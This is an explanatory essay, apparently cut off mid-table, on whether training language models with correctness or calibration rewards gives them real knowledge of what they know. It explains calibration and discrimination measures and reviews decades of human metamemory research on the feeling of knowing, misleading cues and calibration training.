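# Can reinforcement learning teach a language model what it knows?

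## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state how confident they are in an answer, and developers can train them to make that confidence more accurate. Suppose a model has answered many thousands of quiz questions in training and, after each one, received a signal that depended on whether its answer was right. When asked for the capital of Australia, it answers Canberra and says it is 90% sure. When asked who was bishop of a small French diocese in 1320, it gives a name and says it is 30% sure. Over many questions of each kind, its stated confidence matches its accuracy, with about 90% of its answers about capitals and about 30% of its answers about bishops being right.

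Training may have taught the model to detect whether it can recall the fact in question, or it may have taught the model that it usually answers questions about capitals correctly and questions about medieval bishops incorrectly. If it learned only these success rates, it would also state 90% for a capital it had never come across, and 30% for the one bishop it happened to know. We can't tell which it learned from the accuracy of the numbers, because we would expect accurate numbers in either case.

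Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, draw the same contrast with a model that learns, partway through its training, that Paris is the capital of France. Once the model has learned the fact, its confidence should rise if it depends on knowledge, but stay the same if it depends on the topic or difficulty of the question, since the question has not changed. They hypothesize that a vast number of ways of assigning confidence fit a model equally well at any one moment, but that only some of them depend on what the model knows. The difference matters when a system uses its confidence to decide whether to look something up, because confidence based on the topic becomes outdated as the model learns.

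### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, typically billions of numbers. Training adjusts them to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. The program produces longer text by picking a token, appending it and predicting again.

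The answer probability is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. If it gave "Canberra" 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2, and it answered Canberra, the answer probability is 0.7. For answers of several tokens, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the average over the tokens. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, such as "90% sure". The model generates these words like any other text, and nothing in its design forces them to agree with the answer probability.

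Internal activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they arise in a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. Each token enters as a long list of numbers. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other positions in the text. Another part, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the list at each position and often retrieves facts. The running totals are the activations, and the model turns the last of them into probabilities for the next token. Recording activations requires access to the model's parameters, so outside researchers mostly do it on models whose developers have released the parameters.

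A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for correctness, they run the model on several thousand questions, store the activations, label each question by whether the model got it right, and fit a weighted sum of the activation numbers that predicts the label. They then test the probe on held-out questions. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form a simple classifier can decode. As Barez and colleagues stress, finding out whether the model uses that information takes an intervention, that is, changing the activations and watching whether behaviour changes with them. Activations also encode the topic of a question, so a probe that predicts correctness may be detecting the topic.

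### Training on correctness feedback

Developers usually adjust a trained language model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on examples of the desired output. To train confidence this way, they first record which questions the model gets right, then use that record as the target for its stated confidence. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, a person or program scores it, and the training procedure changes the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning shows the model good answers, while reinforcement learning gives it feedback on its own answers. Both methods can supply correctness feedback, a training signal that depends on whether the model's answer was right.

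The usual reward for questions with a checkable answer is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues point out that this correctness-only reward is the same for a lucky guess as for secure knowledge, and the same for a wrong answer however much doubt the model expressed. A calibration reward adds a term for how close the model's stated confidence came to the outcome. This term is calculated with a scoring rule, a formula from the study of forecasting.

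A calibration reward depends on the model's answer, its stated confidence and the correct answer, but not on how the model arrived at that confidence. A model that has in effect memorised its success rate on each topic will therefore receive nearly as much reward as one that detects whether it recalls the answer, wherever topic is a good guide to success.

### Two ways of scoring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

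$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the formula, $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are right and conf is the average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

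Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right and four wrong. That makes 24 pairs of a right answer with a wrong one. The table gives the scores for three ways the model might have stated its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% on the six right answers, 99% on the four wrong ones | 0.40 | 1 |
| 80% on five answers about capitals (four right), 40% on five about bishops (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |

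If a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because every pair of answers is tied. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to warn that a well-calibrated model may not know which of its answers are wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the reverse case in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, where a model reports 100% confidence when it is right and 99% when it is wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, but its confidence in wrong answers is far too high. Milder versions occur in practice. For example, after Damani and colleagues trained a model with the correctness-only reward, its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.36. The model tended to settle on an answer while reasoning, so the probability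 was high by the time it wrote the answer out, whether or not the answer was right.

The row with capitals and bishops bears most directly on the question. Its model uses only the topic, yet its calibration is perfect and its discrimination is well above chance, with 12 wins, 10 ties and 2 losses in 24 pairs. For comparison, Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The invented numbers favor the topic table, and real topics may separate right answers from wrong ones less neatly. Still, a respectable AUROC on a mixed set of questions is weak evidence that a model can tell what it knows, since this model's AUROC falls to 0.5 among the capitals alone or the bishops alone.

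Discrimination at that level is also of limited use. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its lowest-confidence answers, they also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

Simpler measures mislead more easily. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked several models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew each answer. Gemini 3 Flash said yes 96% of the time, and its yes or no matched whether it answered correctly in 91% of cases, the highest rate among the three commercial models tested. But it got 93% of the questions right, so always saying yes would have matched more often. It came last of the three on a measure that discounts a general tendency to say yes.

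Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Psychologists often call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", and Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, use "calibration" for what most others call discrimination.

### Three marks of self-knowledge

The broader terms, "metacognition" and "awareness", are less precisely defined. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no clear definition of metacognition for language models; researchers apply the term to anything from judging one's competence by internal signals to revising a draft. "Awareness" needs even more care. The sense relevant to confidence is functional, meaning that a system has knowledge of its own knowledge that it can report or act on. *AI Awareness*, by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), defines the word in roughly this way and distinguishes it from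 consciousness. Experiments on confidence do not bear on whether language models have subjective experience. Even *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports some success in getting models to notice changes to their own activations, makes no claim about subjective experience.

If a model can achieve both calibration and discrimination using a table of topics, we need other evidence of self-knowledge. Three signs would each rule out a different simple explanation.

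Privileged access is information about one's own state that an outsider with the same question could not obtain. Finding it would show that a model's confidence draws on something in the model beyond the wording of the question. The natural test is to have a second model predict whether the first will be right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) is based on the premise that a model with private information about its own correctness should predict it better than another model can. When two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, though, the second can use its own confidence to predict whether the first will be right. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues that this overlap can hide private information, so a tie does not show that the first model has none.

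The next mark is confidence that stays accurate when cues are misleading. A cue is anything a person or a model uses to judge whether it knows something, such as the topic or, especially in people, a feeling of familiarity. Cues usually go with being right, so the informative questions are those where they do not, such as one about a well-known subject that asks for a fact the model never learned. If confidence stayed accurate on those questions, that would show that it follows the truth of the answer and not just the cues. Some cues are internal. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) singles out output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's answers to a question are on one option. A model that puts 97% of its probability on the same wrong option is highly consistent and almost never right. An outsider who sees only the question cannot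 observe that consistency directly, so a model could have a kind of privileged access and still be confidently wrong about what it knows.

Second-order monitoring is a process, separate from producing an answer, that represents and evaluates the state that produced it and can disagree with the answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) describe a model without such monitoring, which gives its most probable answer and reports that probability as its confidence. This model can report low confidence, but it can never rate another answer above the one it chose, so it has no basis for concluding that it made a mistake. A separate evaluation of the finished answer could supply that basis, much as a person who can't recall a name can still recognise that the name they came up with is wrong.

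Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, and that the first does not guarantee the second. Every task a language model performs uses its internal activations, including labelling film reviews as positive or negative, which nobody calls introspection. Reliable reports don't establish introspection either. A one-line rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold might be right nearly every time without representing the model's state as a state. To distinguish such a rule from real monitoring, they argue, researchers need tests on which the two would behave differently and, ultimately, evidence about how the model is organised inside.

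## How people judge what they know, and when they get it wrong

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on people since the 1960s. They started with the common experience of being unable to recall a name but feeling certain of knowing it. People in this state often pick the name out of a list at once. The feeling of knowing is this sense that one would recognise an answer one can't currently recall. Researchers studying metamemory, people's judgements about their own memory, first measured how accurate the feeling is and later studied what causes it.

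### Two explanations of the feeling of knowing

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced a procedure that researchers still use. People try to recall the answers to a series of questions. For each answer they fail to recall, they judge whether they would recognise it. They then take a multiple-choice test on the questions they missed. In both of Hart's experiments, which had 22 and 16 participants, people did better on the questions whose answers they had said they would recognise, as they should if the feeling of knowing is accurate.

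Later studies have mostly agreed, though feelings of knowing sometimes predict recognition only slightly better than chance. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, analysed the answers of 25 students. The students recognised 34% of the answers they had failed to recall, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their feelings of knowing separated the answers they recognised from the ones they didn't with an AUROC of 0.55.

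Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. People could use such a monitor to decide when to keep searching and when to give up. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lists files by name so that a program can check whether a file exists without opening it. If this view, called the direct-access view, is right, the feeling of knowing should depend on whether the answer is in memory, and it should stay accurate even when people retrieve a wrong answer.

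On the inferential view, people have no such monitor. They infer that they probably know an answer from cues that usually go with knowing, such as a familiar topic or a half-remembered syllable. The inference need not be deliberate, and people may experience it simply as a feeling. Koriat points out that people predict many kinds of events from cues, and nobody supposes they need a special monitor to do so.

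An accurate feeling of knowing fits both views, because cues usually accompany knowledge. To tell the views apart, researchers have to change either the cue or the memory while keeping the other the same.

### Familiarity with the question

According to the cue-familiarity account, familiar words in a question give people a feeling of knowing the answer before they have recalled anything about it. A keen chess player might feel that they know who won a tournament in 1948 because they recognize the tournament's name.

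Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic to test what produces an early feeling of knowing. They trained people on unfamiliar problems and asked them to decide quickly whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. The experimenters showed some pairs of numbers many times without giving people practice at the original problem's answer, for instance by changing multiplication to addition. People were more likely to say they could recall an answer when the numbers were familiar. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing does not come from retrieving the answer early.

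Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested separately how a familiar prompt and a stronger memory affect the feeling of knowing. People learned pairs of words, with the first word later serving as a prompt for the second. In a separate task they rated half of the prompts for pleasantness, which made those prompts more familiar. They also produced some of the second words themselves instead of reading them, which makes words easier to remember. Only producing the words improved recall, and only rating the prompts strengthened the feeling of knowing. If people were detecting the memory itself, producing the words should have strengthened the feeling of knowing, and rating the prompts should not have.

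In a third experiment, however, which used general-knowledge questions, showing people the answer also strengthened the feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe saw problems with that experiment, ran another to correct them, and concluded overall that the feeling depended on how familiar the cue was. Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim reached the same conclusion in 1993. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) reviews these and similar experiments and notes that exposure to the cue could strengthen the feeling regardless of its effect on memory.

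### What comes to mind during the search

People often judge whether they know something after searching their memory for a while, so familiarity with the question can't be the whole explanation. In Koriat's accessibility account, the search brings fragments to mind, such as a first letter, a related name or the occasion when the person learned the answer. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger the feeling of knowing. The person has no direct way to tell which fragments are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

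Earlier experiments had shown that people feel surer they know an answer when they can recall part of it. But the experimenters had required a complete response and counted only the correct parts. Koriat observes that this makes partial recall a circular explanation of the feeling, because it assumes that people know how much of their answer is right without explaining how they know.

His own experiment let people report as much or as little as they liked. Thirty students saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. They spent the next 18 seconds on a distracting task, then reported whatever letters they could remember. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to recognise the string, and tried to pick it out of eight. The ratings rose steadily with the number of letters reported, right or wrong:

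| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing (0 to 100) | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

Koriat compared trials on which people had reported the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. When people reported more wrong letters, they had a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons and worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two trials, people reported four wrong letters, and their feeling-of-knowing ratings averaged 90. Both had recalled the previous string perfectly.

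Wrong letters strengthen the feeling too, but Koriat argues that it was still accurate because most of what people remember about something they have learned is right, so the amount that comes to mind is a good guide to whether they know it. In this case, 89% of the letters people reported were correct.

If this account is right, the feeling of knowing should fail on questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind. Koriat tested this in 1995 by giving 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions. He deliberately included many deceptive ones, such as questions where a wrong answer is better known than the right one. (When asked for the capital of Australia, many people think of Sydney.) For each question, he recorded how many students gave an answer and what share of those answers was right. Students had a stronger feeling of knowing for questions that prompted more answers, whether or not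 they went on to recognise the right one. A stronger feeling went with better recognition when the answers were mostly right, but this relationship disappeared or reversed when they were mostly wrong.

This is strong evidence against a monitor that detects the right answer regardless of what the search turns up. It is less clear whether people can tell correct fragments from incorrect ones at all. In Koriat's letter experiment, people rated their feeling after reporting the letters, so they may have just counted them. Norman and colleagues asked for the rating first and then for anything the students knew about the answer. The feeling grew with each additional correct piece. One incorrect piece also strengthened it, but further incorrect pieces did not.

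Koriat's account can explain some of this. He expects correct information to come to mind more easily than incorrect information, and this ease strengthens the feeling, so people could be somewhat sensitive to correctness without detecting it directly. Norman and colleagues also found that the feeling predicted recognition only when students had some correct piece of knowledge to report (AUROC 0.59). When they had none, the AUROC was 0.51, about chance. A monitor independent of retrieval should have helped most in those cases.

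### Judgements from experience and from belief

In 1997 Koriat extended the idea to judgements of learning, which are predictions people make during or soon after study about whether they will remember something later. His cue-utilization framework is now the leading account of these judgements. Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025), in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, describe its three kinds of cue. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as whether two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues are the conditions of study, such as how many times someone has seen the pair. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's own experience with the material, such as how quickly an answer came to mind.

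People can use these cues in two ways. They may apply a belief about memory, for example that related words are easier to remember. Or they may go by how the task feels, without knowing why it feels that way. Intrinsic and extrinsic cues can affect judgments in either way; related words, for example, also feel easier to study. The distinction matters here because an observer can apply the same beliefs to a learner without having the learner's experience of the task.

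People tend to give extrinsic cues, such as repeated study, too little weight. In one of Koriat's experiments, participants repeatedly studied the same material and took a test on it. Their scores rose from 55% to 85%, but their predicted scores rose only from 50% to 65%.

Experience and belief are difficult to separate in practice. In *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) did so by trying to change only the belief. Their participants saw household objects paired with a kitchen or a bathroom and predicted whether they would remember which room each object was paired with. People expect to do better with ordinary pairs, such as a toothbrush in the bathroom, but they remember odd pairs, such as shampoo in the kitchen, equally well or better. Before the task, half of the participants listened to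 a seven-minute recording that explained this mistake and warned them that ordinary pairs might feel easier to learn.

In experiments with 120 and 121 people, the explanation weakened the mistaken predictions but did not eliminate them. The second experiment showed that they persisted because some participants never adopted the correct belief, while others adopted it but did not fully apply it when they judged individual pairs. People can know that a cue is misleading and still partly rely on it, perhaps because the ordinary pairs still feel easier.

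### Three cues that mislead

A metamemory illusion is a systematic mistake of this kind, in which people's predictions follow something that doesn't affect their memory, or affects it in the opposite direction. The simplest example is print size. In 2008 Rhodes and Castel showed people words in 18-point or 48-point type and asked them to predict which they would recall. People expected to recall more of the large words, but recalled large and small words about equally well. Wei and colleagues report that people who have only read a description of such an experiment make the same prediction about others. These people haven't experienced reading the large words, so belief must account for at least part of the illusion. Schaper and Bayen cite studies in which correcting the belief was enough to eliminate the illusion.

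Font size is a weak cue, and few people would defend it if asked. Ease of retrieval is a much better cue, because things that come to mind easily now usually do so later. In *The Mismeasure of Memory*, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) looked for situations where ease of retrieval would mislead people.

In their first experiment, students answered 20 trivia questions, pressing a key as soon as they had an answer. After each answer, they estimated the chance that they could write it down 20 minutes later without seeing the question again. This final test depends on remembering having answered, and people remember an answer better if they had to search for it. The analysis covered 79 students, with each student's answers split into four groups by speed, averaging 2.8 seconds in the fastest group and 10 in the slowest. Students gave their highest predictions to the fastest answers, which they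 later recalled least often, and their lowest to the slowest, which they recalled most often.

The second experiment replaced the trivia with lists of 13 unrelated words. As 103 students recalled each list, most also predicted which words they would recall again at the end of the session. The words people recall first tend to be the last ones on the list, which are still fresh in mind but are soon forgotten.

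| Order in which students recalled the words | Predicted chance of recalling them again | Actually recalled again |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 52% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 53% | 62% |
| Third quarter | 51% | 62% |
| Last quarter | 42% | 60% |

Students more often forgot the words that had come to mind first, though they had expected to forget the ones that came to mind last. A third experiment, in which the experimenters controlled which word pair each student had to recall, gave a similar result. In that experiment, students with poor recall raised their predictions for the pair they had just seen, but students with good recall did not. Some people apparently understand that they may soon forget something they can easily recall now.

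Benjamin and colleagues describe a negative relationship between predictions and recall in every experiment, but in the first, the correlation between a student's predictions and their recall across individual answers was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second it was −0.18. Ease of retrieval made the predictions useless in the first experiment and mildly misleading in the second, and many other factors also contributed.

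### When most people are wrong

The third misleading cue is the most important for language models, because it affects confidence in an answer that someone has already given. In a 1976 experiment that Koriat summarises, English speakers had to choose the translation of words from unrelated languages and say how confident they were. People do surprisingly well at this, but Koriat had also included words that most participants got wrong. Greater confidence went with being right on the words that most participants got right, but with being wrong on the others.

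Koriat reported the same reversal in 2008 for two-choice general-knowledge questions. The most popular answer is usually right, so testing whether confidence follows popularity or truth requires questions whose most popular answer is wrong. On those questions, people who chose the wrong answer were more confident than people who chose the right one.

Koriat's 2012 self-consistency model explains how a person's confidence could track an answer's popularity without the person knowing what other people think. When choosing between two options, people think of a handful of considerations, each favoring one option or the other. They choose the option with more support, and their confidence depends on how lopsided that support is. People who grew up with similar information draw on a similar stock of considerations, so an option that most of the stock supports will be both the popular choice and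 the one people choose with most confidence.

A small calculation shows how this produces the reversal. Suppose someone draws seven considerations at random from a stock in which 70% favor the right answer on an ordinary question, but only 30% do on a deceptive one.

| Split among the seven considerations | Chance of being right, ordinary question | Chance of being right, deceptive question |
|---|---|---|
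| 4 to 3 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 to 2 | 93% | 7% |
| 6 to 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 7 to 0 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The person's confidence depends only on how the considerations split, so it is the same for both kinds of question. High confidence is an excellent sign that an answer is right on ordinary questions and an equally good sign that it is wrong on deceptive ones. The person cannot tell from the considerations which kind of question they are facing. Output consistency in language models is a close counterpart of the cue people use here.

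In 2021 Caziot and Mamassian made a similar argument about perception. They biased what people saw in two experiments. One used adaptation, in which looking at one stimulus for a while changes how the next one appears, and the other changed how often each stimulus occurred. People's confidence shifted along with their reports of what they saw. They could judge how likely they were to give the same report again, but they were unaware that their perception was biased. Caziot and Mamassian concluded that confidence is an estimate of self-consistency, not of correctness. People have access to the stimulus only through perception, so it's hard to see how their confidence could have corrected for the bias without some outside source of information.

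### The best evidence for direct access

Most researchers now favor the inferential view, but some findings still suggest that people have more direct access to their memories. In 1987 Yaniv and Meyer asked people questions and then had them decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. People were better at this when the word was an answer they had failed to recall but felt they knew. The unrecalled answer seemed to be partly active in memory, and the feeling of knowing might reflect that activity. Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, replicated the result but asked whether familiarity with the topic could explain it. Someone who knows a lot about sailing will tend to feel they know the answers to sailing questions, and will also quickly recognise sailing words.

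Eye movements provide another way to detect a memory without asking about it. Chua and Solinger (2015), in *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, had 66 people learn which face went with which scene. The participants later saw a scene, rated how likely they were to recognise its face, and then chose among three faces. When they had given a high rating, they looked at the correct face sooner and for longer. The feeling of knowing therefore went with some access to the right answer. A direct-access account predicts this, but so does an inferential account if fragments of the face came to mind along with the scene. After choosing, participants were more confident the longer they had looked at the chosen face, whether or not it was correct.

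Krasnoff and Souza (2024) make the most developed recent case for direct access in *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later*. They argue against psychologists who compared people's predictions with the wrong kind of memory and so rejected direct access too quickly. People usually predict right after studying an item, when it is still in working memory, the small store of things they are holding in mind. The later test depends on long-term memory. If people read the strength of the memory they have when they predict, their predictions could come from direct access and still be wrong about the later test.

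To test this, Krasnoff and Souza had 30 students memorise the colours of 200 objects, in sequences of two or four. Holding four colours in mind is harder than holding two, but sequence length doesn't affect how well people remember the colours later. After each sequence, the students predicted how well they would remember each object's colour at the end of the experiment. They predicted better memory after the short sequences. Their predictions also correlated more strongly with how well they could reproduce the colours right away than with how well they remembered them at the end. Three further experiments, one with pairs of words, gave the same result.

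Krasnoff and Souza also make the fair objection that hardly any of the research on illusions has checked whether a manipulation such as font size affects working memory. If large words are briefly easier to hold in mind, people who predict better memory for them may be responding to a real difference in memory strength.

The finding shows that people can sense how well they are currently holding something in mind. It doesn't show that they can sense what long-term memory contains, which is what Hart's monitor was supposed to do. In these experiments, the strength of people's working memory was a misleading cue to the memory they had to predict. Krasnoff and Souza say that their experiments don't test whether people also use other cues. A person could therefore have direct access to their present state and still make wrong inferences about their future memory.

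### Predicting one's own memory and other people's

If people judged their memory only by cues that anyone could see, they should predict other people's performance as accurately as their own. Comparing the two kinds of prediction therefore tests for privileged access.

In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) ran a demanding version of the test. They asked 168 students general-knowledge questions, had them rank the ones they missed by feeling of knowing, and then tested them on those questions in one of four ways, such as multiple choice or relearning the answers. The researchers compared each student's ranking with two rankings made without the student's input. One was based on how many people in an earlier sample had recalled each answer, and the other on the average feeling of knowing among people in that sample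 who had missed the question.

They measured accuracy with a correlation called gamma, which runs from −1 to 1. Gamma is closely related to the AUROC and easy to convert into the chance that, of two questions with different results, the predictor ranked the one with the better result higher.

| Predictor of a student's performance | Gamma | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people recalled the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
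| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

Students' own feelings predicted their performance better than other people's feelings did, so the students must have drawn on something specific to themselves. But other people's success rates on each question predicted it better still. This advantage was clear only on the two multiple-choice tests, out of four kinds of test. Inconsistent rankings do not seem to explain why the students' feelings predicted less well. When the experimenters repeated some comparisons, students gave the same judgement 83% of the time, and most of the changes involved questions they had ranked close together.

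This comparison sets a high bar for the students, since few outsiders know how many people can answer a given question. *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993) used more ordinary outsiders. An observer watched each of 106 people try to answer questions. The person, the observer and a judge who knew almost nothing about the person then predicted which of the missed answers the person would recognise. People predicted their own performance best, observers came second and judges last. Both the people's and the observers' predictions were related to visible behaviour, such as how long someone took before giving up and how plausible their wrong answers were. A close observer can therefore pick up some, but not all, of what people know about their own memory.

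Wei and colleagues reviewed the research on predicting other people's learning and reached a similar conclusion. People usually predict their own memory better than outsiders do, which the review attributes to mnemonic cues. An outsider can see that two words are related but can't feel how easily the second one came to the learner's mind. When outsiders have such cues, much of the learner's advantage disappears. In an experiment by Vesonder and Voss, learners studied sentences over several rounds, while listeners and observers predicted how well they would do. The listeners heard the learners' attempts at recall, but the observers didn't. In the first round, all three groups were about equally accurate. In later rounds, the listeners predicted as well as the learners, and both did better than the observers.

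Access to past results doesn't always close the gap between learners and observers. Serra and Ariel told both groups how the learners had done on a first test. Both then predicted the learners' results on a second test more accurately, but the learners made better use of the information, presumably because they also remembered things about the first attempt that the results didn't include. When people have very little information about others, as in Helm and Growns's study of memory for faces, they predict others' performance no better than chance but still predict their own better than chance.

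People may interpret the same cue differently when judging themselves and when judging others. Koriat and Ackerman had students either study a list at their own pace or watch a video of someone else doing so. When judging themselves, students took a long study time as a sign that an item was difficult and gave it a lower chance of recall. When judging the person in the video, they assumed that more study would lead to better memory. But students who had studied the list themselves before watching the video also took the other person's long study times as a sign of difficulty and lower recall.

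The human evidence therefore supports a limited kind of privileged access. Nelson and colleagues use the term for information that other people happen to lack, such as whether someone once took a geography course. People have such information about their own memories, including how an attempt at recall felt. This doesn't require a monitor that detects what is in memory, because people can make inferences from private cues as well as public ones.

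### Cue validity

The accuracy of a judgement depends on cue validity, which is how strongly the cue correlates with being right in a given situation. The same person can use the same cue well in one situation and badly in another, and the difference can be large. In a well-known experiment by Nelson and Dunlosky, which Wei and colleagues describe, people who predicted their recall immediately after studying an item reached a gamma of 0.38. When they waited a short time before predicting, gamma rose to 0.90, which means they ranked 95% of pairs correctly.

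On the usual explanation, people judge whether they will remember an item by trying to retrieve it and noticing how easily it comes to mind. Right after study, nearly everything comes to mind easily, so ease is a poor predictor of later memory. After a delay, only the items in long-term memory still come to mind, so people's judgements become more accurate even though their insight into their memory hasn't improved. Krasnoff and Souza instead propose that people read working memory at first and long-term memory later. On either explanation, accuracy depends on how closely what people can sense when they make the judgement matches what the later test will require.

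Validity also depends on which questions the experimenter chooses. People look good at knowing what they know on a quiz of ordinary questions, because the answers that come to mind are mostly right. If the experimenter adds enough deceptive questions, the same people, judging in the same way, will look poor at it. Koriat concluded that a correlation between the feeling of knowing and later performance reflects how good people's memories are more than how well they monitor them.

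## What feedback and reward teach people and animals about their own knowledge

If people judge what they know from cues, feedback could make their confidence more accurate in two ways. They could keep using the same cues and learn which percentage goes with each feeling of confidence, or they could learn to use better cues. Only better cues would help them tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

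Suppose a quiz player reports 90% confidence in 100 answers, of which 75 are right, and 70% in another 100, of which 60 are right. After seeing these results, the player rescales the two confidence levels to 75% and 60%. The calibration error falls from 0.125 to 0, but discrimination, measured by AUROC, stays at 0.59 because it depends only on which answers get the higher confidence.

### Training people to be calibrated

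Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

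Rescaling would explain this well. The results of 200 judgements are enough to show someone that they are too confident, and ten more sessions add little. Rescaling would also explain the limited transfer, because the right correction depends on the questions. Someone who learns to take 15 points off their confidence on a hard quiz will be underconfident on an easy one.

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared two kinds of feedback. Performance feedback, which told people how accurate their probability judgements had been, reduced their overconfidence. Environmental feedback, which taught them about the subject they were judging, improved their discrimination, which is the ability to separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

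### Rewarding accurate confidence

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a human version of a calibration reward could improve people's discrimination. The analysis covered 61 online participants. In each of eight training sessions, they decided 270 times which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). The program adjusted the brightness to keep everyone right about 75% of the time, so that changes in skill at the task wouldn't distort the measures of confidence.

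After every 27 trials, people received points. A control group of 32 earned them for the level of difficulty they had reached. The other 29 earned them for confidence that matched the outcome. For this group, the program converted the four ratings into probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and scored each answer as follows:

$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{outcome} - p)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before and after the training, everyone also took tests without feedback, including a memory test in which people picked which of two images they had seen before.

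The training raised the average score of the group that earned points for confidence, while the control group's score fell. The gain was similar for new kinds of image and for the memory test. But this score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so Carpenter and colleagues also measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could, given their skill at the task. An efficiency of 1 means that the person uses all the information behind their choices when judging their confidence.

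Efficiency rose in the group that earned points for confidence, but not in the control group. Average confidence also rose, but it jumped in the first training session, whereas efficiency climbed gradually over all eight. Carpenter and colleagues ran simulations in which a general rise in confidence lowered efficiency, so the rise in confidence can't explain the gain in efficiency. They could not tell whether that gain carried over to the memory test. Only the gain in the combined score clearly did, and people can raise that score just by using the rating scale differently.

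We can see how by calculating the average score for each rating:

| Rating | Probability the program assigned | Average score if guessing (50% right) | Average score if 75% right | Average score if 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
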